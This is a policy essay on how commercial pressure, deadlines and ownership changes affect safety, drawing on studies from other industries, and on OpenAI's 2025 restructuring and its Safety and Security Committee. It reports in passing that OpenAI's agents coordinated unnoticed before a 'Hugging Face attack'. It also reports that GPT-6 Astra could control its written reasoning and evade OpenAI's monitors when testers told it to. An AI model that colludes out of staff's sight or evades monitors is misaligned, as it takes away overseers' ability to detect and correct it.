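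Developers could estimate how much a longer test would find from records they probably already have. Suppose a company records the day its testers find each serious flaw. If each undiscovered flaw is found at a rate of 0.5 a week, the testers will find about 63 out of every 100 in the first two weeks and another 23 in the next two. A longer test would add little if almost everything turns up in the first few days, at least for the kinds of flaw the company knows how to look for, but the company is stopping too soon if its testers are still finding new problems on the last afternoon. An employee who wanted two more weeks could then tell her managers roughly how many more flaws the testers would find in that time.

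## Commercial pressure and ownership in other industries

Other industries have the comparison groups that AI lacks. Economists can compare the injuries and deaths that followed across thousands of factories, drug approvals or nursing homes with different deadlines or owners. Their results are relevant to Robinson's worry about OpenAI, that smart people who try to make good choices can still run a careless company. Theorists had explained how this might happen long before frontier AI developers existed.

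### Drifting toward an accident

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory to explain how commercial pressure leads to large accidents. He described everyday work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, exhaustion and accidents. Staff keep trying small changes in how they do their jobs. Managers favor the changes that save money, and staff favor the ones that save effort. These preferences move the work away from bankruptcy and exhaustion, but they also tend to move it toward an accident, even if nobody makes a reckless decision.

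People notice when money is short or hours are too long, but they often can't see how close an accident is. A dangerous plant has several layers of defense, so an employee who skips one check usually sees no harm from it. He also can't tell how far his colleagues in other departments have weakened the other layers.

Suppose four departments each run a check that catches 90% of dangerous faults, so that only 1 fault in 10,000 gets past all four. Then each department, under pressure to save time, lets its check slip to 70%. A manager who believes the other three checks still work as designed would think his own change had raised the rate to 3 in 10,000. The actual rate is now 81 in 10,000, and if faults are rare, years may pass before anyone finds out.

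Rasmussen's example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. He traced the accident to decisions about the ship's design, the berths, the cargo, the number of passengers and the timetable. Different people had made these decisions at different times, each trying to keep costs down in one part of the business. A single lapse then set off the disaster, but Rasmussen believed that when an organization is in this state, if one lapse doesn't cause an accident, another will.

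If he is right, a complaint about pace or money can be correct even when nobody has broken a rule. He also thought that investigators learn little from finding a broken rule. Staff almost never follow instructions to the letter, and civil servants can go on strike by doing so. After any accident, therefore, someone turns out to have violated an instruction, and punishing that person leaves the pressure in place.

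The theory's weakness is that Rasmussen supported it with investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Such investigations leave out companies that drifted toward an accident and then corrected themselves, as well as companies that faced the same pressure for decades without drifting.

Rasmussen didn't think drift was inevitable. A safety campaign can counter it, but only while the campaign lasts. He was wary of simply adding a safety margin, because people adapt to the margin and use it up. At an AI company, for example, engineers who knew that testers had two extra weeks might check their own work less carefully. He preferred to show people where the danger begins and let them practice working near it.

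### A race that nobody wants to lose

Rasmussen treated competition as one source of pressure on a company. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the competition itself, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has an ability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

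In an example with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams start at 90% safety, and neither knows its own ability or its rival's. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning is worth 0.9 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.009. The cut also makes its AI slightly more dangerous, but this matters only in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so the team loses about 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep cutting until they reach 50% safety, where the two are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%, although both teams would have been better off staying at 90% safety.

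With *n* teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least as large as *en*. Here is how it changes with the number of teams, their enmity and what they know, keeping *µ* at 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows anyone's ability | Chance of disaster if every team knows everyone's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
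| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the danger, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, so does knowing each other's abilities, because a leader with a close rival has to take large risks to stay in front. Anthropic therefore had a better excuse than self-interest for hiding evidence of how much AI was speeding up its research. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach the kind of agreement Amodei was asking for in September.

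The model counts against the idea of a careful company at the frontier, because adding a fourth team raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75% when *e* and *µ* are 1 and the teams have no information. But every team in the model behaves the same way, so none can set an example for the others.

These percentages follow from the chosen values and aren't forecasts. If *µ* were 2, so that ability counted for twice as much, two teams with no information would both choose complete safety. The model also assumes that skipping precautions helps a team win, a point on which people at AI companies disagree. If customers refused to buy from a careless developer, or if careful training produced a better product, the incentive might disappear. The model shows how a race could make well-meaning teams dangerous, but only evidence about real companies can establish whether they behave this way.

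### Drugs approved just in time

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is one place to look for such evidence, because its experts must decide by a fixed date whether a product is safe enough to sell. Under a 1992 law, it collects fees from drug companies in return for quicker reviews. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the agency promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

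In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's deadline were more likely to later leave the market for safety reasons or receive a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American label. The FDA objected that it could not reproduce their numbers. In July Carpenter admitted that he had missed four or five warnings, but said the FDA's records had errors too, and he published his data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the researchers had originally found problems with 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. After the correction, the figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226.

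That is roughly 13 drugs against 11, so a few mistakes could change the result a lot. The two sides also disagreed about which drugs belonged in which group. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* quotes FDA official Douglas Throckmorton as saying the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In Carpenter's corrected data, only 28% of approvals came that late.

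Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tried again with 337 drugs. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. They suspected that the FDA was hurrying the last stage of its reviews, when it settles label wording and risk-management plans. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, answered that the new data also contained clear errors. After correcting these and adjusting for other differences between the drugs, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so his employer had an interest in the result, though that doesn't make the corrections wrong.

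The deadlines clearly changed the timing of FDA decisions. Once they were in force, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, a pattern that didn't exist before 1992. It is still disputed whether the hurry made the decisions worse.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines deadlines that were not set by law. Regulators in several countries approve far more drugs in December than in any other month, apparently to finish pending work before the year ends. December accounts for 15% of American approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. December drugs had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The difference was largest when regulators had left an unusually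 large share of the year's approvals until December. Drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving also had more reports in the United States but not in Europe, which makes it harder to attribute the pattern to the drugs themselves.

This is better evidence that haste has an effect, but it has limits. With those controls, the American result for December falls just short of statistical significance, while the European one is clearly significant. Doctors and patients report adverse effects unevenly, and popular drugs get more reports because more people take them, though the result held when the researchers adjusted for popularity in the American data. They couldn't count the patients helped by earlier approval, so they don't claim that the haste did more harm than good.

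*Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026) examined an FDA program that sped up drug development, apparently without causing harm. Since 2012, the program has offered companies developing especially promising drugs close guidance from senior FDA managers. It cut the time these drugs spent in clinical development by 23%, and they caused no more reported adverse effects per patient than similar drugs outside the program. One of the researchers works at the FDA, so the agency is again partly judging itself. But the paper gives a plausible reason for the result: experienced regulators helped companies design simpler trials, and the standard for approval stayed the same.

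So the effect of speed may depend on how the time is saved. OpenAI says automation has made its testing more efficient, which would resemble the guidance program. The week of tests before GPT-4o's launch party is more like a regulator's December rush.

### Meeting the forecast

Financial targets, like deadlines, put pressure on managers. Stock analysts forecast each listed company's earnings, and investors may sell their shares if the company misses the forecast by even a penny per share. Managers who are slightly behind therefore have a strong reason to find a little more profit wherever they can.

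Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether companies meet analysts' earnings forecasts at the expense of their workers' safety. They matched forecasts with injury records from the U.S. workplace safety regulator for 2002 to 2011, covering 868 companies and 35,350 yearly records from individual stores, factories and other sites. Companies that just met or barely beat the forecast had more injuries than companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at about 12% in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). A summary reposted by Metroforensics (2017) gives a range of 5% to 15%.

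Injuries were more common where these companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, and where each employee had produced more. Rasmussen would have predicted something similar. The study didn't assign forecasts at random, so another difference between the companies may explain part of the gap. Poor management is an unlikely explanation, because badly run companies would probably miss their forecasts too, and the companies that missed had fewer injuries.

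The effect was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and among companies that depended on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. Managers seem to overlook safety less when they face penalties for doing so.

Attention from the stock market isn't always harmful. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies with more analysts following them have fewer injuries, especially if their internal governance is weak. The two findings can both be true, because an analyst who asks about accidents on an earnings call gives managers a reason to prevent them, but may also publish a forecast that managers try to meet by cutting the training budget late in the quarter.

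Some evidence also supports the executives who say that revenue pays for safety. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rise when a company has more debt or unexpectedly runs short of cash, and fall when it receives a windfall. A desperate need for money is therefore a reason to worry about workers' safety, even at a company with no forecast to meet. An AI company, though, can also spend a windfall on competing to develop AI faster.

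### When the owner changes

Studies of ownership changes have reached conflicting results, even about the same kind of business. In *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?*, Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002) examined American hospitals that became for-profit. More patients died in the first year or two after conversion, while staffing fell and profits rose sharply. The decline in quality was much smaller after that. They found no similar decline when hospitals gave up for-profit status.

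Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014), writing in *JAMA*, found no such harm. They compared 237 hospitals that had converted to for-profit ownership between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that had not. Profit margins improved by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 at the others, but death rates among Medicare patients did not rise at the converted hospitals relative to the others. The findings may differ from those of the earlier study because Medicare had since begun to publish figures on hospital quality, which made it harder for new owners to make cuts unnoticed. The later study is also larger and used a matched comparison group, so it deserves more weight for hospitals today.

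The evidence about nursing homes is more alarming. Private equity firms buy companies, try to make them more profitable and usually sell them within several years. According to Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021), Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and two colleagues used national data from 2000 to 2017 to study what happened when these firms bought nursing homes. Most American nursing homes were already for-profit, so the researchers could separate the effect of private equity from that of the profit motive in general.

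*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised patient mortality by 11%. The homes also had fewer nurses and complied less well with care standards. The mortality estimate corrects for the fact that homes bought by private equity firms took in healthier patients on average, which would hide any harm in a simple count of deaths. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the increase at 10%, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. The 11% estimate applies only to patients whose choice of home depended on the factor used for the correction, so it may not hold for everyone.

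Yet private equity firms seem to have made other workplaces safer. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found a large and lasting fall in injuries after these firms bought companies listed on the stock market. *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*, from the University of Georgia, puts the fall at 11% to 15%. In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues reported no such improvement at companies that were already private, and linked the fall at listed companies to relief from the market's demand for short-term results. That fits Caskey and Ozel's finding about forecasts. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety in American coal mines got worse under publicly listed owners, mainly in the mines whose productivity rose most.

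A factory's new owner may have a financial reason to prevent injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value falls substantially as its injury rate rises, and a private equity firm plans to sell the companies it buys. A nursing home's owner faces less market pressure, since the government pays for much of the care and families can't easily judge its quality. If this explanation is right, for-profit status alone is a poor guide to risk. Risk depends more on who notices the harm, how soon, and whether the owner loses money because of it. The consequences of OpenAI's conversion would then depend on its details, as they did when hospitals converted.

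### The shuttle and the screensaver

These researchers all counted common harms. The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* is a well-documented case of schedule pressure contributing to a rare disaster, though the pressure was political and budgetary, since NASA had no shareholders. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. The damaged wing failed during re-entry on February 1, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and organization had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

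NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and risked losing political support for the rest if it didn't. One manager sent colleagues a screensaver that counted down to the date. Foam had been falling off fuel tanks for years without destroying a shuttle, so managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece came off and struck one of the boosters. Managers asked for an investigation of the cause but let its due date slip until after *Columbia*'s flight.

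Engineers saw the foam strike on film the day after the launch and worried about the wing. The team assessing the damage wanted the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit, and there were three separate attempts to get images. Linda Ham, who chaired the group managing the mission, asked who had a formal requirement for them. Nobody she consulted knew of one, partly because the engineers had sent a request through their own department. Managers cancelled the effort, and the engineers then had to estimate the damage with software designed for debris hundreds of times smaller.

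The board wrote that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe. They couldn't do that without pictures. Rodney Rocha, one of the team's leaders, drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. Other engineers told investigators that they feared ridicule if they raised contrary views.

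Ham was also due to help manage the next shuttle launch, about a month later. If the foam turned out to be dangerous, NASA's rules would have required a delay, which could have pushed back the space station. So she was responsible both for judging a hazard and for keeping to a schedule that the hazard threatened. She might have made the same decision without a deadline, since she and many others believed that foam was too light to do serious damage.

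NASA could be cautious about other hazards. In the summer of 2002, it had grounded the whole fleet to repair small cracks in fuel-line liners. Those cracks were visible, but the engineers needed pictures to show that the wing had a hole in it. This is consistent with Rasmussen's idea that people respond to a boundary they can see.

The engineers' request was a safety objection by any definition, since it concerned possible damage to a particular wing, but that didn't help them. Richard Blomberg, who had just stepped down as head of NASA's outside safety panel, had also raised a strategic objection. He told Congress in April 2002 that he had never been so concerned about shuttle safety, because NASA was putting off upgrades and repairs and nobody would know when the safety margin had become too thin. He said he wasn't worried about the next flight or the one after it.

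He was right about the margin, but a manager who had taken his advice might have spent the money on new equipment and still ignored the foam. People who count strategic objections as safety concerns can point out that he saw trouble coming nine months ahead, while those who keep the two separate can reply that he hadn't identified anything specific for an inspector to fix.

The board treated the schedule as a safety matter. It recommended that NASA match its flight schedule to its resources and regularly check whether deadlines were adding unacceptable risk. It also wanted an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. But the board had hindsight, and investigators of a successful program would probably also have found deadlines, budget cuts and engineers who kept quiet.

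Statistical evidence suggests that protecting people who speak up makes ordinary workplaces safer. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) examines American states that forbade employers to fire workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Injuries fell substantially, and these rules explain 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Some of the improvement may have come from the compensation claims, because employers who have to pay for injuries have more reason to prevent them. Such a law wouldn't have helped the shuttle engineers much, since they were afraid of looking foolish.

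### From injuries to catastrophes

Some harms from AI are common enough to resemble those in the studies. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice, or takes advantage of a lonely user to sell something, may do so thousands of times a day. Like a nursing home's owner, the company might save money by letting quality slip in ways that customers can't easily judge. So Hitzig's fear that advertising would gradually weaken OpenAI's promises has reasonable support from other industries. Drug approval is probably the closest parallel to testing a model before launch, because both require experts to look for hidden flaws before a set date. The drug studies suggest that rushing may let more flaws through, but they don't suggest that working quickly always does.

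The studies provide much less evidence about the mass casualties that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is meant to prevent. Caskey and Ozel could detect a 12% difference because injuries are common. A researcher needs about 1,200 accidents in each of two equal groups of companies to have a good chance of detecting a difference that size. If each frontier AI developer had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, 1,200 disasters would take about 120,000 years of operation, combined across companies. Even if commercial pressure doubled the risk, a researcher would need about 75 disasters to be reasonably confident of it.

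Small accidents are not always a reliable guide to the risk of large ones, because the two can have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. But a program that keeps workers from slipping on stairs doesn't keep a corroded valve from failing. An AI company could likewise reduce the number of rude or false answers its chatbot gives while its control over experimental models gets worse.

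The incentives may also differ. In the workplace studies, pressure did less damage where employers had to pay more for injuries, and new owners had a reason to make factories safer because injuries lower a company's value. Both protections depend on the company paying for the harm it causes. A company worth $1 trillion would be ruined by $1 trillion in damages and would lose nothing more if the damages were $10 trillion. Its owners would then have too little financial reason to pay for precautions against the larger disaster, even if they respond sensibly to the risk of ordinary accidents. In this respect, the workplace studies may understate the danger of commercial pressure in AI.

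## Whether OpenAI's restructuring changed the level of risk

OpenAI's restructuring changed who profits from the company's models, who can dismiss its directors, and what those directors may consider when they approve a release.

### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Training large models soon cost more than donors were giving, so in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and any profit beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit.

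In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would fund health care, education and science. The company dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. It said the nonprofit would stay in control, but it would still remove the caps on profit. The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions.

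Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, compares the old structure, the first plan and the outcome in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). One of the campaign's leaders, Page Hedley, worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
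| What the nonprofit controls | The whole business | Nothing | Safety and security decisions, and the choice of directors |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly between 9% and 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

As the table shows, the final structure protects the mission less than the 2019 structure did, but much more than OpenAI's first proposal would have. People who know the facts well can therefore disagree about whether the restructuring was good for safety.

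### The promise to stop competing

The twelve former employees asked to file their brief in April 2025, when the December plan was still OpenAI's official position. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to the company's mission, partly because of a promise in the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The Charter suggests that this would typically apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

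The promise to help a careful rival addresses the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, where teams skip precautions to keep a rival from winning. A team that has made this promise has less reason to skip them.

Shareholders would have a strong incentive to break such a promise. Suppose OpenAI is worth $500 billion and a safer rival is a year ahead. If OpenAI stops and helps, its shares might be worth $50 billion. If it rushes, it has a one-in-five chance of overtaking the rival and keeping its full value, so its shares are worth $100 billion on average. Shareholders would do better by racing, even though OpenAI would probably lose and an accident would mostly harm other people. A board with a duty only to the mission could order the company to stop. The former employees feared that without such a board, OpenAI would follow the incentive to race, which would also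 lead it to cut corners on safety long before any rival came that close.

The promise has a large loophole because OpenAI decides whether a rival is "value-aligned". If it didn't want to stop, it could find something wrong with the rival's project.

Todor Markov claimed in the declaration accompanying the brief that the Charter was a smoke screen. This is in tension with the brief's main argument, because if the Charter and the nonprofit's control never restrained the company, removing them would add little risk. The board's failure to keep Altman out in 2023 also suggests that the nonprofit's control was weak. The former employees could answer that a legal power is worth keeping even when one board has failed to use it, because a later board might do better and an attorney general can ask why the power hasn't been used.

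The court refused to accept the brief, so the former employees' arguments played no formal part in the case. The attorneys general were more receptive. Not For Private Gain sent them an open letter in April 2025 urging them to protect the nonprofit's control, and a second on May 12, after OpenAI backed down, arguing that control in name would not by itself put the mission ahead of profit. The final agreement required the new corporation to adopt the Charter, and a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got." But Not For Private Gain points out that the Charter's promise to stop and assist is missing from the corporation's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding. The group has asked OpenAI to explain how it would keep the promise.

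### Why OpenAI wanted the change

OpenAI has mainly argued that it needs more money than a nonprofit can raise. The company made this case at trial to defend its capped-profit subsidiary (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Its lawyers also said that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026).

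OpenAI did need capital. Some investors had reportedly made part of their money conditional on a restructuring, and a developer that can't buy chips will soon fall behind. But this argument for restructuring assumes that OpenAI should keep competing, while the former employees wanted it to remain willing to stop. More capital reduces risk only if OpenAI is safer than whoever would take its place, or if it spends enough of the money on safeguards to offset the risk from the extra competition.

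OpenAI also pointed to what the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would gain. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. The Foundation has pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and to technical work on "AI resilience". That much money could pay for safety research that no product company would fund. Not For Private Gain calls the plans laudable if carried out well, but warns that the Foundation may avoid research that could expose flaws in OpenAI's own models. OpenAI had not announced when the money would be spent.

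### The duty to consider only the mission

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh shareholders' interests as well as the public benefit. But clause 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the directors of OpenAI's corporation to consider only the mission when a decision concerns "safety and security issues".

The difference could determine whether a launch goes ahead. Suppose delaying it by three months would cost shareholders $2 billion and spare the public $1 billion in expected harm. Directors who gave both figures equal weight would launch, while directors bound by clause 8 would have to ignore the $2 billion and would normally wait.

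Directors wouldn't always wait, because the mission can also favor speed. If the delay deprived the public of $1.5 billion in medical benefits, a director thinking only of humanity would launch. A director might also launch if they believed a less careful company would otherwise reach AGI first. Clause 8 excludes profit from the decision but still allows most of the arguments executives make for moving quickly.

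It also applies to directors, but managers make most of the decisions that affect a test. A manager who cuts nineteen days from the testing plan may never tell the board.

### The committee that can halt a release

Clauses 9 to 11 require the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to remain a committee of the nonprofit, with "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release it judges too dangerous, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

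Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chaired the committee when the restructuring took effect. The chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's. He can attend all meetings of the corporation's board and its committees, and receives the same safety information as its directors. But OpenAI can't tell him what it doesn't know, and its agents worked together for months before the Hugging Face attack without the staff noticing.

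The memorandum mostly preserved powers the committee had held since September 2024. It also gave the attorney general a right to complain. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and the San Francisco Superior Court can hear disputes. But *Not For Private Gain* notes that a document OpenAI hasn't published appears to define the full extent of the committee's powers.

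### Two boards, mostly the same people

The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. When the restructuring took effect, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, so the directors were mostly supervising themselves. The power to appoint and remove directors would be a strong form of control if different people sat on the two boards.

Clause 14 required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI must also provide yearly training for directors who sit on both boards, covering their separate duties. The training may help a conscientious director remember which duty applies at a meeting, but it can't give the nonprofit an independent view of the corporation's decisions. Not For Private Gain warns that if most directors are loyal to the corporation first, the nonprofit's power to appoint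 directors would mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Robinson cited Christiano's warning about losing control of AI. Christiano is an expert on alignment and has worked on AI safety for the government. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with this kind of expertise. If Christiano stays off the corporation's board, his appointment also meets the requirement in clause 14. Bret Taylor still chairs both boards.

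The nonprofit could also give up its control. Its power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, which its board may decide to relinquish under clause 2. It would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The attorney general would have enough time to go to court but could not veto the change.

### Is a launch date a safety issue?

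Under the 2019 structure, OpenAI's directors had to put the mission first whether they were discussing a failed test or the price of ChatGPT. It made no difference to their duty whether anyone called a decision a safety matter. Since October 2025 it has made a great deal of difference, because the duty to consider only the mission applies to safety and security issues and to nothing else. The memorandum gives no full definition of such an issue. One reasonable reading would be:

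| Decision | Is it a safety and security issue? | What the corporation's directors may consider |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model that failed a safety test | Yes | Only the mission |
| Cut a four-week safety test to nine days | Very probably, since testing is a safety process | Only the mission |
| Launch 12 models a year instead of six | Unclear | Shareholders' profits too, if the answer is no |
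| Give safety researchers less computing power | Unclear | Shareholders' profits too, if the answer is no |
| Raise the price of ChatGPT | No | The mission and shareholders' profits |

Most of the disputes over pace and money fall in the unclear rows. Suppose an employee complains that 12 launches a year are too many, and her manager answers that the number of launches is a business decision. If he is right, the directors may weigh shareholders' profits when they set that number. The usual reason for separating safety from strategy is to keep reports clear and counts meaningful, but at OpenAI the distinction also affects how much protection the public gets.

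They could reply that a company can use one definition for its statistics and another for its directors' duties. That would work as long as nobody at OpenAI uses the narrower statistical definition to answer the legal question. For example, a quarterly report could count a complaint as strategic even though it concerns a decision in which directors must ignore profit.

The SSC has some power to settle unclear cases. Clause 8 expressly covers everything its members do in that role, so if the committee reviewed the launch calendar, its members could consider only the mission. Kolter seems to favor a broad reading of the committee's role. He told the Associated Press that its work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and goes well beyond threats to humanity's existence, according to Fortune (2025).

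An employee who disagreed with the committee could not enforce the memorandum herself, because only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to it. Her best option would be to tell the attorney general that the directors had applied the wrong duty.

### Lobbying and the tenfold warrant

Not For Private Gain describes the concessions as a substantial improvement on the first plan but identifies two gaps that bear on risk. The first is lobbying, which the memorandum doesn't expressly treat as a safety and security issue. If OpenAI helped defeat a law requiring outside tests of new models, every developer would face less scrutiny, so the effect on risk could be larger than that of any single launch. Yet OpenAI's directors could consider the law's cost to shareholders.

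The second is the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed and might bias the SSC when it reviews a model.

A tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year. Delaying one model by three months would hardly change the odds of reaching that target with so much time left. The incentive to avoid delays would be much stronger if the price had risen ninefold by 2039, for example, because a small further rise would then determine whether the Foundation gained a great deal or nothing.

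For now, the Foundation's ordinary shares are probably a bigger temptation. At the value set in October 2025, a launch that raised OpenAI's share price by 5% would add $6.5 billion to the value of the Foundation's shares. The 2019 structure had a similar problem, because the nonprofit would have received all profits above the caps and so gained enormously from extreme growth. Not For Private Gain supported keeping the nonprofit's right to those profits.

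Clause 8 should exclude the Foundation's gains too, since the Foundation is a stockholder. But a director might tell himself that another $6.5 billion for curing diseases would serve humanity, and therefore the mission. It would be hard for an outsider to prove that he had been thinking about money.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. OpenAI replied that his donations had come with no conditions and that he had supported commercial structures while he was involved. Musk headed a rival developer and stood to gain if OpenAI had to change course.

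On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely.

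Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult for him. Unless an appeal succeeds, the case leaves OpenAI's structure in place without settling whether the company betrayed its original purpose.

Given the three-year time limit, the finding implies that by about August 2021, four years before the restructuring, Musk knew or had reason to know about the conduct he objected to. Some of the commercial pressure that critics blame on the new corporation was therefore probably present under the old structure, with its profit caps and controlling nonprofit.

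### Has the committee used its veto?

The SSC is not publicly known to have halted a release or overruled Altman. Its best opportunity to do so came in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. The company had concluded that its safeguards were good enough. It also disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI's rules allowed the release, but the committee could have treated these findings as a reason to wait.

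The committee may have discussed the matter at length and agreed with the executives. OpenAI described the model's dangers and safeguards in some detail but did not mention the committee. It is also not publicly clear what part, if any, the committee played in cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra later that month.

A veto can work without being used, because executives who expect the committee to block a bad model may hold it back themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1. But a committee that approved everything would also have no vetoes, so outsiders can't tell from the number of vetoes whether the committee is effective. Written records of the committee's reasons, made at the time of each decision, would help, and Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require them. The campaign also argued that the committee needs full-time staff because part-time directors can't effectively check a company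 with thousands of employees. Its *Sept 2026 update* (2026) says the committee "supposedly" has a right of approval.

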